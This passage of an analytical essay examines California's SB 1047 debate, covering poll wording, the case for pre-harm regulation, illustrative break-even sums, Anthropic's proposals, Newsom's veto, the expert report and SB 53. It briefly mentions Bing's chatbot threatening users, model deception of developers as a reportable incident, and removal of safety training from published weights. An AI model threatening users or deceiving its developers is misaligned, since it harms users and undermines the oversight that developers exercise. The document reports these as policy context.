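People in this debate also used the word "existential" imprecisely. Astral Codex Ten described AI-assisted bioterrorism as one of several "smaller" existential risks that had recently come into focus. Many people would call the same attack a catastrophe or terrorism. So some supporters who said "existential" and some who said "mass casualties" were thinking of the same event.

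### What the pollsters asked

The dispute over how to describe the bill extended to polling. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which supported the bill, asked California voters about it in July 2024. The question in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It then gave the supporters' argument that powerful models might help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. This was the language Wiener used, and the question did not mention extinction.

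AIPI (2024) also gave voters the opponents' case, which was that supporters were "fear mongering" and that the bill would create needless red tape, drive companies out of California and harm small and open-source developers most. This was a fair summary, but the description of the bill was flattering because it left out the audits and the state's power to stop a release.

In August, opponents circulated a poll with a very different question. *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (sl8, 2024), an internet forum post, reproduces part of the poll. Voters heard that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such regulations might drive jobs and investment out of the state. The first claim was misleading, since the bill's cost thresholds excluded most startups.

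Other supporters' polls found even larger majorities than AIPI's first one. Economic Security Project Action, which calls itself a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned a national survey and reported the results in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). It also cited the earlier Californian poll by David Binder Research that Gandhi had used against the members of Congress. AIPI's *Poll* asked Californians about the bill as it stood while Anthropic was seeking changes.

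AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions for another poll with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who is sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that more than six in ten voters supported the bill, and Astral Codex Ten gives the exact figures.

| Poll | People asked | For | Against |
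|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | California voters | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, bill as written | California voters | 65% | 25% |
| AIPI with Ball | California voters | 62% | 25% |
| David Binder Research | California voters | 77% | — |
| YouGov | Registered voters nationwide | 80% | — |
| Opponents, August | Likely California voters | 28% | 46% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by 39 percentage points in AIPI's July poll but trailed by 18 in the opponents' poll. Likely voters differ somewhat from voters in general, but probably not enough to explain a 57-point gap. Most of the gap must come from the polls' wording, which suggests that many people had no firm opinion of the bill and reacted to the description they had just heard.

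Voters who worked in technology also supported the bill. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that 64 percent of them were in favour and 17 percent against, a slightly better result for the bill than among voters as a whole. Support differed by party, with 71 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans in favour, though more Republicans supported the bill than opposed it.

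The poll with Ball is the best evidence of what Californians thought, because someone who disliked the bill helped write the questions. Its result was close to AIPI's own and far from the opponents'. It can't show whether the sponsors' choice of language persuaded people. To test that, a pollster would have to ask half the sample about biological weapons and power grids and the other half about extinction, then compare the answers.

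## The case for legislating before a harm has happened

Many of SB 1047's supporters accepted that no AI system had yet caused anything like the disasters in the bill, but they wanted California to act anyway. Wiener told TechCrunch that people had too often let a technology do damage first and regretted it later. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," he said, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* repeats the remark.

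Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell made this case to Newsom and the leaders of the Legislature on 7 August 2024, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They were replying to investors who had called the risks science fiction. The professors admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought them "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing, and believed that some could emerge within years. Two weeks later, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, sent their own letter. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, endorsed the bill on his blog after the Legislature passed it.

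Their argument has four steps:

1. Some losses would be permanent. Nobody can bring back the victims of an epidemic, or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.
2. Warning signs come before a disaster, and there were already some in 2024.
3. Legislatures are slow, so a law that waits for a disaster will come too late to prevent it.
4. The precautions cost little compared with what they might prevent.

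Few opponents denied that such losses would be permanent. They disagreed with the rest.

### The warning signs

In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) listed things that had already gone wrong at OpenAI. They wrote that the company had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, suffered a major security breach, and supplied the technology for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users. Several prominent safety researchers had also left. None of this caused a catastrophe, they argued, because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

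These incidents give some reason to doubt that OpenAI would have handled a dangerous model well, but they are not evidence that such a model was coming. Saunders and Kokotajlo relied on the opinions of others for that claim, including a paper by 25 scientists in the journal *Science* and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the worst case was "lights out for all of us".

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more direct evidence. It wrote to Newsom on 21 August that its work with specialists in biodefence and cybersecurity showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years (Anthropic, 2024). The letter did not include the test results, so Newsom would have had to take the company's word for the trend. But the forecast gave a time frame, so people could check it later.

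### How much time a legislature would have

The Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024), which supported the bill, pointed out that lawmakers were still trying to catch up on data privacy and social media. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's push to regulate AI goes too far* criticises the bill but fairly summarises this worry as the view that, when something grows exponentially, "the time to act is when it feels too early".

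Dean Ball, who had helped to write the questions for one of the polls on the bill, gave the most careful reply in his newsletter. In *The Timing of AI Regulation* he proposed waiting until someone had demonstrated the potential for catastrophe more clearly, and said he would not necessarily be shocked if that happened soon. Legislators could then write a better law, and Congress might write it instead of California. He argued that waiting would be disastrous only if three things were all true:

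- Models would leap from doing little harm to being capable of catastrophe.
- Those models would be out of control, because someone had published them, run them carelessly or built them for a malicious purpose.
- Governments would stay indifferent while this happened, probably over six to 18 months.

Ball found the leap quite believable but doubted the other two. He wrote that companies that keep their models private can watch for misuse and cut people off, and that a company like Meta would have to be fanatical to publish a model it knew to be catastrophic. He also pointed out that governments took extraordinary control of daily life within weeks of the start of the pandemic.

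SB 1047 is a useful test of Ball's timetable. The bill took about a year to get from Wiener's outline to the final vote, and the first outside audits would have come more than a year after that. At that speed, a legislature could pass a law within Ball's 18 months but not within his six, and the audits would be late in either case. Governments can move faster in an emergency, but the pandemic is an awkward example for Ball because governments acted after the virus had spread.

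Someone can also want a law without believing all three of Ball's conditions, as long as they think each has a realistic chance of coming true. To use made-up figures, if the leap has a 50 percent chance, a loss of control has a 30 percent chance given the leap, and government inaction has a 30 percent chance given both, then there is a 4.5 percent chance that waiting ends in disaster. Even if Ball called that unlikely, he could be wrong to ignore it.

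Ball and the bill's supporters could agree about how AI would develop and still disagree about what to do. Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, thought the bill would make the most difference if the dangers grew gradually and governments could respond step by step. If AI went out of control suddenly, he wrote, the law would be tissue paper in front of a tank. But waiting is also safest when the dangers grow gradually. One of his readers compared the bill to regulating the first carmakers before anyone had died in a car accident. Cars kill a few people at a time, so legislators can learn from each crash. They could learn in the same way from AI if it first caused a $5 million cyberattack and then a $50 million one, but an engineered virus might not give them the chance to learn from smaller harms first.

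In *California’s AI safety bill is under fire* (2024), Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, called the companies' objections serious but argued that the companies would work in good faith to fix a flawed law only if it was already in force. He expected them to have little reason to work on a new one after a veto. He was too pessimistic, since Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, though that law was milder.

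### A break-even sum

Whether the precautions were worth their price depends on three quantities. Call the yearly cost of complying with the law *C*, the loss from a disaster *L*, and the amount by which the law lowers the yearly probability of that disaster Δ*p*. The law is worth having when

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose compliance costs all developers a combined $40 million a year. This figure and the others in the table are invented and serve only to show how the calculation works.

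| Disaster | Loss | Smallest worthwhile cut in yearly probability | Equivalent to preventing one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest cyberattack that counted as a critical harm | $500 million | 8% | 12.5 years |
| Attack that kills 1,000 people, at $10 million a life | $10 billion | 0.4% | 250 years |
| Long blackout across several states | $50 billion | 0.08% | 1,250 years |
| Severe engineered epidemic | $5 trillion | 0.0008% | 125,000 years |

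A law can't reduce a probability by more than the probability itself. If the yearly chance of a $500 million cyberattack were 5 percent, a law that prevented every such attack would save an average of $25 million a year, so it would not be worth $40 million a year. If the yearly chance of each disaster is 2 percent and the law prevents a quarter of them, Δ*p* is 0.5 percentage points. The law then saves an average of $2.5 million a year if the loss is $500 million, $50 million if it is $10 billion, and $250 million if it is $50 billion.

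Harms near the $500 million threshold, which the two sides discussed so much, may therefore have been too small to justify the law's cost. Most of the case for the law rests on much larger disasters, though these can still be far smaller than extinction. On these numbers, someone who thinks human extinction is impossible should still support the law to prevent attacks that kill a thousand people.

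None of the supporters' letters contained such a sum. Bengio and his co-signatories called the bill "remarkably light-touch" for risks on this scale and wrote that sandwich shops and hairdressers faced more regulation. They pointed out that developers would need no licence or permission to train a model and would assess their own risks. Developers also would not be strictly liable, meaning liable for a catastrophe even if they had taken proper care.

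### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all of them fail for extinction by AI. The first is to look at past cases, as an insurer does with accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for large asteroid strikes using physics and thousands of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is to rely on people's judgements, which differ enormously.

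Their main example comes from a forecasting tournament held in late 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

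A good track record would not show whom to trust either. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1 percent, she would call a one-in-a-million risk one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with confidence.

This matters most in the last row of the table. If the law cuts the yearly chance of the $5 trillion epidemic by one in 10,000, it saves an average of $500 million a year, far more than it costs. If it cuts the chance by only one in a million, it saves $5 million, which is less than it costs. No forecaster can reliably tell which of those reductions is right, and the calculation looks most favourable for the disasters whose probability is hardest to know.

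The smaller harms in the bill are better understood than extinction. Large cyberattacks already happen, and the NotPetya malware of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage without AI. In 2024 it was unclear how much difference AI would make, but researchers can at least partly measure this with experiments.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers replied that people who think nobody can estimate the risk should not be so sure what would raise it. In the essay, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. They argue that a liberal state should not do so because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The principle is respectable, but someone who cares more about preventing deaths than about avoiding unnecessary rules may place the burden elsewhere.

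They favoured government policies that would help on balance even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Whistleblower protection and published safety protocols would probably pass that test, but the power to keep a model off the market would not.

### The victims of precaution

The $40 million in the table covers only compliance. If the law also discouraged companies from publishing models that doctors and scientists would have used, *C* should include the cures and discoveries that were delayed or lost. If these losses came to $960 million a year, *C* would be $1 billion, and every percentage in the table would be 25 times as high. To be justified by preventing attacks that kill a thousand people, the law would have to cut the yearly probability of such an attack by 10 percentage points.

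Some supporters accepted that open models would suffer. In the comments on his blog, Aaronson imagined a company that finds its model can help start a pandemic, trains it to refuse such requests, and publishes the weights. Someone else removes the safeguards in a day, and another person uses the model to kill ten million people. Aaronson thought the company should not have published the weights if it understood what would follow, and that stopping it was the law's "intended effect". He is surely right about that model, but a law would do harm in doubtful cases, where a company holds back a harmless model because its lawyers can't rule out the danger.

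Precautions can also make people less safe. A reader called Neil pointed out to Aaronson that, because a court would compare a developer's safety protocol with those of its rivals, companies would have a reason to copy one another. If they all made the same mistake, their safeguards would fail together. But copying spreads good practice as well as bad, and aircraft have become very safe under common standards. The danger is greatest when nobody yet knows what good practice is, as with AI in 2024.

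### Would the argument justify any rule?

Ball worried about the precedent of regulating new technologies on "almost entirely speculative risks". If a large enough loss can justify a law no matter how improbable the loss is, legislators can defend almost any rule by describing a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments do not put much effort into preparing for alien invasions, despite the potential loss.

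The break-even calculation does not justify preparing for an alien invasion, because Δ*p* is the amount by which a rule would reduce the probability of harm, and nobody can say how a rule in California would make an invasion less likely. SB 1047 had a stronger case, because people can test whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus, and its developer can do something about it if it does. But the bill's supporters had little evidence of how much the required precautions would reduce the risk.

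Aaronson thought the only sensible fear among SB 1047's opponents was that a mild law would lead to a much harsher one. He replied that this would count against any regulation of AI.

Like Wiener, he and the four professors thought that people who were sure AI could do no serious harm had no reason to fear liability for it. This argument works well for a law that only imposes liability, but SB 1047 also required tests, audits and yearly statements, which developers would have had to pay for even if the sceptics were right.

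### Anthropic's middle way

Anthropic had proposed something closer to a pure liability law. In a letter to the Assembly appropriations committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood. It agreed that, although most existing systems could not yet cause a catastrophe, the trend suggested a strong likelihood that they would in the near future, and that companies did not have enough incentive to prevent it. But it objected to "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state would decide in advance what precautions were good enough and sue companies that fell short.

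The company based this view on its own experience. Its leaders had spent months writing a policy for testing models and adding safeguards as the models became more dangerous, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It thought a state agency that had never built a frontier model would probably do worse, and might force the whole industry to adopt poor methods.

Anthropic wanted a law with three parts. Developers of models costing over $100 million would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could punish them for having no protocol, violating their own or lying about it, and could act against an imminent catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a terrorist had used the model. Anthropic wrote that a developer can train a model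 to refuse to help a terrorist, whereas a laptop maker can't stop one from using its product.

This is a good answer to the complaint that legislators were guessing. The companies that know the most would choose the precautions, and could lose money if they chose badly. Anthropic also hoped to win over honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril".

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a developer worth $10 billion contributes to a disaster that costs $50 billion, it can lose at most a fifth of that amount while others bear the rest, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster. Deterrence is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, which are the main reason for having a law.

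The August amendments adopted many of Anthropic's proposals. In its second letter, the company said the new text was about halfway between the old bill and its own version. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. It still disliked the state's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, the mandatory audits, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which it had wanted to extend to 15 days. It also thought AI was advancing so fast that the public needed regulation soon, but that the same speed meant nobody knew which rules would work. It favoured adaptable rules at first and thought detailed requirements might make sense in as little as two or three years.

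Anthropic would have had to obey SB 1047, so it had an interest in making the bill less strict. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic asked for, but contrasted its specific requests with OpenAI's opposition. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It still preferred federal rules but was unwilling to wait for them.

### What "evidence-based" policy requires

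After the veto, researchers took up the general question of how much evidence legislators should have before regulating AI. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 online article by 17 of them, called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. It proposed that researchers classify the risks, study the marginal risk of each, classify possible policies, and plan which policy to use in which circumstances. Two critics of SB 1047, Fei-Fei Li and Ion Stoica, were among the 17.

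Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a legislator who waits for evidence may make it harder to get. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. After Bing's chatbot threatened users, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, in case the documents end up in court. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A clean record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights.

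Casper and his colleagues also compared calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, and set a passage from the congressional Democrats' letter to Newsom beside old statements on smoking and climate change. This is unfair to the members of Congress. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking killed people, and the industry was trying to cast doubt on it. In 2024 much of the evidence on AI did not exist yet. The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but it does not show that Lofgren did. Casper and his colleagues were more justified in objecting that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

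Casper and his colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what a developer may do with a model, from process regulation, which limits how the developer goes about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to delay a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing information.

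They ask legislators to adopt 15 such measures, including registering large models, reporting risk assessments and incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully enacted nine of the 15, and the United States had fully enacted one, an AI safety institute. SB 1047 contained versions of at least eight. By their standard, most of the bill did not need to wait for proof of harm. The main exception was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, where a mistake would have had the most serious consequences.

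Casper and his colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible". That may be true, but other process rules can be a nuisance even to a company that favours regulation. Anthropic, for example, complained about the 72-hour deadline and about overly precise testing requirements.

The two camps have since moved closer. In July 2025, 20 scholars, including Li, Stoica and Narayanan, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025; Stanford HAI, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, 2025). Several of them had also worked on the expert report that Newsom commissioned, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published that June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* argues that policy should help produce scientific evidence as well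 as draw on it. Where experts disagree about a risk, it advises policymakers to look for ways to produce evidence faster. Lofgren had treated the immature science as a reason to put SB 1047 aside for further study, whereas Bommasani and colleagues treat it as a reason for a government to act, though not necessarily to restrict anyone.

Someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough for a ban. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, for this role. NeurIPS has the expertise but is not independent of the industry. Casper and his colleagues found that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers accepted there in 2023.

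## The governor's veto, the expert report and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but he sided with neither camp on how much evidence was enough. In his veto message to the state Senate, he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting (Newsom, 2024). He called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and severe consequences for bad actors, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

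Newsom's other actions that day support this. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he signed SB 896, a bill by Senator Bill Dodd that required the state's Office of Emergency Services to study how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. The office was already examining the energy supply with AI companies, and Newsom told it to examine water next, then communications. He would hardly have assigned this work if he thought such attacks were purely fictional.

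| Part of the opponents' case | Newsom's position |
|---|---|
| There is no real problem to solve | Rejected |
| The state should wait until a disaster has happened | Rejected |
| California should leave the matter to Congress | Rejected, especially while Congress does nothing |
| A law must rest on empirical evidence | Accepted |
| The law should look at how people use AI, not at the size of the model | Largely accepted |

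### What counted as evidence for Newsom

Newsom used two standards of evidence in his veto message. He said that the state could not wait for a disaster before acting, but then praised the bills he had just signed for dealing with "specific, known risks", and federal officials for preparing guidance against "demonstrable" ones. These terms were close to Lofgren's, and a legislator who applied them strictly could not act until the first disaster had happened.

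He tried to reconcile the two by asking for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define the phrase, but it presumably means measuring what successive models can do and projecting the trend. Suppose specialists score 60 percent on a test of practical virology, and the best models score 20 percent one year, 35 percent the next and 50 percent the year after. Nobody has been hurt, so someone who counts only completed harms has no evidence. The trend is still good reason, on Newsom's standard, to expect a model to overtake the specialists within a year. The forecast could be wrong, because progress might stall or people who do well on a written test might fail in a laboratory.

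This is a better standard than either side had offered. It lets a state act before a disaster, but a frightening story is not enough to meet it. But Newsom did not explain why SB 1047 failed it. Anthropic's August letter had described a trend of this kind without giving the test results, so he had reason to want more evidence. However, the bill would have required developers to run such tests and keep records of them.

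Senator Scott Wiener responded angrily to the veto. In a statement from his office, he said that some of the leading minds in AI had helped to craft the bill and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". That is a weak reply, since experts can base a bill on a guess. He was more persuasive when he complained that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the text.

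### Small models and harmless uses

Newsom's other main complaint was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

Newsom may well have been right that small models can be as dangerous as large ones. A small model trained only on the genetics of viruses might help an attacker more than a huge one that mostly writes emails. But this is also a prediction about models that might appear, and he offered no evidence for it in the same message where he faulted the bill for lacking evidence. Nor does it support the view that the harms are speculative. If he was right, there is more danger than Wiener's bill allowed for, and the obvious remedy is a broader law.

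Wiener mocked Newsom's veto message for complaining that the bill went too far and not far enough. The two complaints are consistent, because a badly aimed law can burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Newsom thought the bill burdened harmless uses, writing that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

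This was the weakest part of his message. The bill placed its duties on the developer of a model, not on a shop that used the model to answer customers' emails. Newsom's three tests suit a program that screens job applicants or reads X-rays. They would miss the case that worried the bill's supporters most, because a chatbot can explain to a stranger how to grow a virus without making a critical decision or handling sensitive data.

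### The working group

Newsom asked three academics to help the state develop a better approach: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final report on 17 June, with Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer as lead writers. Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill, and Stoica, who had opposed it, reviewed the draft.

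Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They followed the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts led by Bengio, in sorting risks into two groups by the state of the evidence. There was clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and violations of privacy. The evidence was unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale job losses. Some experts thought these harms were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

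Lofgren had made nearly the same distinction in August 2024, and most of the harms in SB 1047 fell on the side with weaker evidence. The group disagreed with her about what that meant for policy. It wrote that evidence-based policy does not have to wait for "observed harms" and can also draw on theory, simulation, history and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. It argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

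The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly convincing. It shows that a prediction can be excellent evidence, but not that the predictions about AI are. Physicists could predict the effect of a nuclear weapon because they had a well-tested theory of the atom, and as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out, nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Predictions about AI therefore have to rely mostly on tests of models, and the group itself called current testing methods "nascent and ad hoc".

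The group therefore concentrated on measures that would produce better evidence. It recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices and testing, that outsiders check those claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of incidents. It also told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the idea Kapoor and colleagues had developed and Lofgren had cited against Wiener.

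### The lessons from history

Three longer historical cases supported the argument for acting early.

- **The internet.** Its designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. By 1976, researchers were warning that existing systems were very hard to secure, and had documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974 with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread beyond his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Governments responded mostly to individual incidents, and many of the early weaknesses became permanent.
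- **Tobacco.** Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. The manufacturers' own research confirmed the harm, but they publicly stressed uncertainty and lobbied for a mild warning on the packet. In 1998 they agreed to a settlement with the states that would cost them at least $200 billion over 25 years.
- **Oil and gas.** By 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute had linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Oil companies went on to model global warming quite accurately while describing it in public as uncertain.

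In the tobacco case, companies hid a harm that had already happened. That is a good argument for making AI developers publish their test results, but a legislator can learn little from it about harms that have not occurred. The internet case is mixed, because by 1976 the researchers could already cite hundreds of crimes.

The oil case is the closest match, since scientists predicted most of the damage with models before anyone could observe it. The group also cited the Stern Review, a report for the British government. It estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5 percent of world output every year, and that preventing it would cost about 1 percent. But the climate scientists, like the physicists, had a well-tested theory to calculate from.

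In all three cases the people who gave the warning were right. A fairer test would include some false alarms, such as one from the 1970s that the group did not discuss. Many biologists feared that splicing genes would create dangerous new microbes, so the United States government restricted the research, then relaxed the rules as the fears faded. A sceptic could cite that episode as a reason not to regulate too early, though a supporter could reply that temporary rules did little lasting harm.

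The expert report briefly cited pesticide controls, building codes and seat belt requirements as rules that had worked. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. Regulators credit them with saving more than 8,900 lives a year. The group conceded that AI policy differs in an important way, because software crosses borders easily, while a pesticide or a building stays in one place.

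### From "speculate" to "analysis"

In the final version, the group took warnings of the most extreme risks somewhat more seriously than it had in the draft, but did not claim they were more likely to be right. In March it wrote that if "those who speculate about the most extreme risks" were right, the consequences of doing nothing would be extremely serious, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). By June the same sentence referred to "those whose analysis points to the most extreme risks". In both versions the group wrote that it was uncertain whether these people were right.

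In the more substantial change, the group added several paragraphs on the evidence. It wrote that evidence had grown, even since March, that AI models contribute to the risk of novices making CBRN weapons and to concerns about loss of control. In April OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

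Two of the other warnings that the group quoted in the new version, also from OpenAI and Anthropic, date from late February, before the draft appeared. Most of the examples were companies' judgements of their own products. A company might exaggerate the danger to make its model sound powerful, or play it down to avoid regulation, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. The group's answer was "trust but verify", meaning that the state should use what companies know but let others check it.

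The group kept its statement that the evidence for these risks was inconclusive. That is consistent with saying that the evidence had grown, since evidence can grow without becoming conclusive.

People on both sides of the earlier fight welcomed the draft. Dean Ball, who had been glad of the veto, called it a "promising step". CalMatters reported praise from Wiener, a technology trade association and Daniel Kokotajlo, though Kokotajlo wanted more specific proposals. The most hostile reaction it reported was from Jonathan Mehta Stein, whose organisation had sponsored bills to protect voters from AI. He thought the draft mostly amounted to advice to wait and see, which could slow down laws against harms already documented. Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025) reported that some groups that wanted strict rules against catastrophe backed the proposals,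 while other critics of the industry asked for tougher ones.

### What SB 53 asked for

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began as a scaled-down version of SB 1047, and he added transparency rules after the working group reported. The Legislature passed it in September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

The main difference is that SB 1047 would have required developers to be careful, while SB 53 requires them to disclose the precautions they take. A large developer has to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of large-scale death, injury or property damage. It also has to publish a report on each new model it releases.

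| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remained | No general ban |
| Shutdown | The developer had to be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
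| Liability for harm | The state could sue over harm caused by a breach | No new liability for harm caused by AI |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

The state can still impose civil penalties on a company that breaks the disclosure rules. After the vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, which presents the bill as a way to make companies' existing voluntary promises binding. It adds that companies would have to report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, including some in which a model deceives its own developer.

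Wiener had moved well away from his earlier approach by a July draft of SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the draft would have required a developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons. SB 1047 would have banned the release if the risk was unreasonable. The committee's staff also stressed that the July draft set no particular standard. A developer only had to explain "whether and how" it dealt with catastrophic risks.

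A developer that considers such risks science fiction could therefore have written a very short framework. In 2024, Anthropic wanted sceptics to have roughly this freedom, but it also wanted them to share the liability if a catastrophe followed. SB 53 gives them much of that freedom without adding liability. Developers still face other pressures, because customers, journalists and insurers can read a thin framework, and a court might consider it in a lawsuit under existing law. The July bill also prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could not have claimed to run tests it did not run.

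The change in approach made the dispute over evidence less important. Most of a developer's duties under SB 53 are what Casper and his colleagues call process rules, and a state needs much less evidence to justify these than to justify a ban. If the fears are groundless, a company loses some staff time and publishes reassuring results.

SB 53 kept the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticized most in 2024. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, whether or not anyone uses them in a high-risk setting. The working group had advised against relying on computing power alone, because it is a poor guide to how people will use a model. The group also doubted thresholds based on company size, which could miss a small firm with a powerful model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The Assembly committee nevertheless added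 a revenue threshold in July to spare startups. Under the July bill, if the state found that smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report it to the Legislature, which would have had to pass another law to cover them.

Newsom may have changed his mind about small models, or they may never have been his main reason for the veto. A more charitable explanation is that a badly placed threshold does less damage in SB 53, which requires developers to publish documents, than in SB 1047, which could have stopped a release.

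### Why SB 53 passed where SB 1047 failed

Wiener's explanation was that the evidence had grown. His release quoted the working group's new paragraph on CBRN weapons and loss of control, and he made the same point to the Assembly committee. The evidence may have persuaded some legislators, but it does not explain Newsom's decision very well. He had accepted in 2024 that the danger was real, and *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) does not mention any new evidence of it. If growing alarm had been the main cause, the new law would probably also have been stricter than the one he had vetoed, but SB 53 is much milder.

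SB 53's mildness is a better explanation. It dropped the parts of SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest: the duty of care, the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown rule and the audits. The Assembly committee had tried to restore yearly audits, starting in 2030, but the final law did not include them. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm approval, endorsed SB 53.

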